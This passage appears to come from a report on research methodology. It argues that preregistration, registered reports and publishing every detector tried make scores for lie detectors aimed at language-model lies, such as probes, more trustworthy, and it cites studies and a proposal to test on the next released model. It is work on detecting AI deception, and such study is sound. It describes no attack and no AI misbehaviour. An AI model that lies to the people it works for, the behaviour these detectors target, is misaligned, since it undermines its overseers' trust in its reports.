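Research on human lying shows why researchers might need to commit to an analysis before seeing the results. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke (2019) examined published studies of behaviours that are supposed to give liars away. Using simulations, Luke found that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and low statistical power may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects.

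The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her team predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy by combining signs such as a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative language. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, the findings did not seem to carry over when she tested them on new cases. Either optimistic bias or a difference between the old and new cases could explain this.

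Registered reports provide the best evidence that committing to an analysis in advance changes results. In this format, editors and reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and if they accept it, the journal publishes the paper whatever the outcome. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and counts more than 300 journals that now offer it.

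*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis had a positive result in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is implausibly high because, even if every hypothesis had been true, the studies would have needed about a 96% chance of detecting a real effect, and many psychology studies are far too small for that.

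Preregistration without a journal's commitment to publish seems to have less effect. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. It left out registered reports to isolate the effect of preregistration, since researchers also adjust those in response to peer review. The share of positive results was almost the same, at 69% for the preregistered studies and 68% for the others. Average effect sizes were 0.29 for the preregistered studies and 0.36 for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 against 116, and 55% of them based their sample size on a power calculation, against 23% of the others.

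The two comparisons aren't directly equivalent, because Scheel and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis in each paper, while van den Akker and colleagues counted many results per study. Researchers also chose whether to preregister, and those who did may have differed in other ways. Still, the contrast makes sense because, as van den Akker and colleagues point out, registered reports also prevent publication bias. Under an ordinary preregistration, the author still has the same reasons to want a positive result, and often nobody checks the paper against the plan. An analysis plan for a lie detector is therefore likely to help most when a reviewer or competition organiser checks it and the builder has to publish the result either way.

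### Exploration, late plans and bad data

A fixed plan restricts only the final test. Builders can still explore as much as they like on development data, which is important because nobody knows in advance which layer or prompt will work, and many useful findings come from unexpected results. They can explore the test data too once they have reported the planned result.

Committing to an analysis in advance doesn't seem to make research less original either. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports about as novel and creative as the ordinary papers, and much more rigorous.

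Vague plans are a more serious problem. The plan "We will use the best layer" allows researchers to choose the layer on the test data. A plan can also be specific but set criteria that are too easy to meet. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt their knowledge direction from new questions, and it met all 11 criteria they had set beforehand. But the new direction was almost identical to the old one, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, and they scored both on the same test rows, so the new direction was almost certain to meet the criteria. The researchers say that this result is not independent evidence.

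Builders can preregister an analysis plan after seeing the results. The time stamp shows when they posted the plan, but not what they had already seen. This is a particular problem for lie detectors, because anyone can download a public benchmark and an open model, run the whole analysis, and preregister it the next day.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers develop their method on existing models, preregister it, and run the deciding test on the first suitable model released afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist at the time of preregistration, nobody can have seen its results.

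The researchers tested the idea with 11 configurations of prompts and settings on two tasks in which there was no real effect to find. In one, language models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020. In the other, they judged which of two daily food diaries had fewer calories. Configurations that produced a false finding on one model failed to produce one on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. The researchers also preregistered a test on a future model, which turned out to be Grok 4.20. Of the seven configurations that had produced false findings on the previous model, six did not produce them on Grok 4.20.

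However, the pass mark for the diaries was low. A configuration counted as producing a false finding if the model picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model guessing at random would do so about 31% of the time, so roughly three in ten chance findings could pass again by chance. A plan for a lie detector should set a stricter pass mark.

Builders would have to adapt the method for probes, because a probe's weights work only on the model it was trained on. They could freeze the training recipe, use it to train a probe on the next model, and test that probe on the model's own lies. The plan would need precise rules for which models qualify, so that builders couldn't skip one with a disappointing result. Thomas and colleagues recommend rules clear enough for an outsider to apply, including when to abandon a model that gives too many unusable answers.

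Planning the analysis in advance doesn't fix bad data. If a third of the answers labelled as lies are honest mistakes, the builder can follow the plan and still get a meaningless score. If all the scenarios involve role-play, the result will apply only to role-play. Writing the plan may help a builder notice such problems, but someone still has to check the labels and collect better scenarios.

### Publishing every detector tried

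A builder who has already looked at the data can no longer preregister, but can still publish the score of every detector tried. Readers can then compare the top-scoring detector with the rest and estimate how far its score is likely to fall on new data.

Unlike a single preregistered score, the full list shows how much a result depends on the builder's choices. In the competition entry, for example, the conditions in the table above scored between 0.657 and 0.799. Variants that Al Zami and colleagues added after seeing results ranked between 11th and 28th.

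But the builder decides what goes on the list, and near-duplicates can distort any summary of it. Suppose two designs score 0.90 and eight others score 0.60, for an average of 0.66. If the builder adds ten small variations on the two good designs, each also scoring 0.90, the average rises to 0.78, although no detector has improved. Listing scores by type of design makes this easier to spot.

The list also doesn't show which score to believe. Someone who wants to use a detector has to pick one, and picking the one with the top score brings back the optimistic bias. The best arrangement is to preregister one main detector and publish its score with those of all the others, marking which detectors the builder added after seeing results.

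A complete list can be too long to record reliably by hand. The 290 or so modules from EleutherAI could produce up to 7,830 scores on 27 evaluation sets. The evaluation script can save every score automatically, including those from failed ideas. Even then, the log covers only the builder's own attempts, so it omits the search behind any layer or prompt taken from an earlier paper that used the same benchmark.
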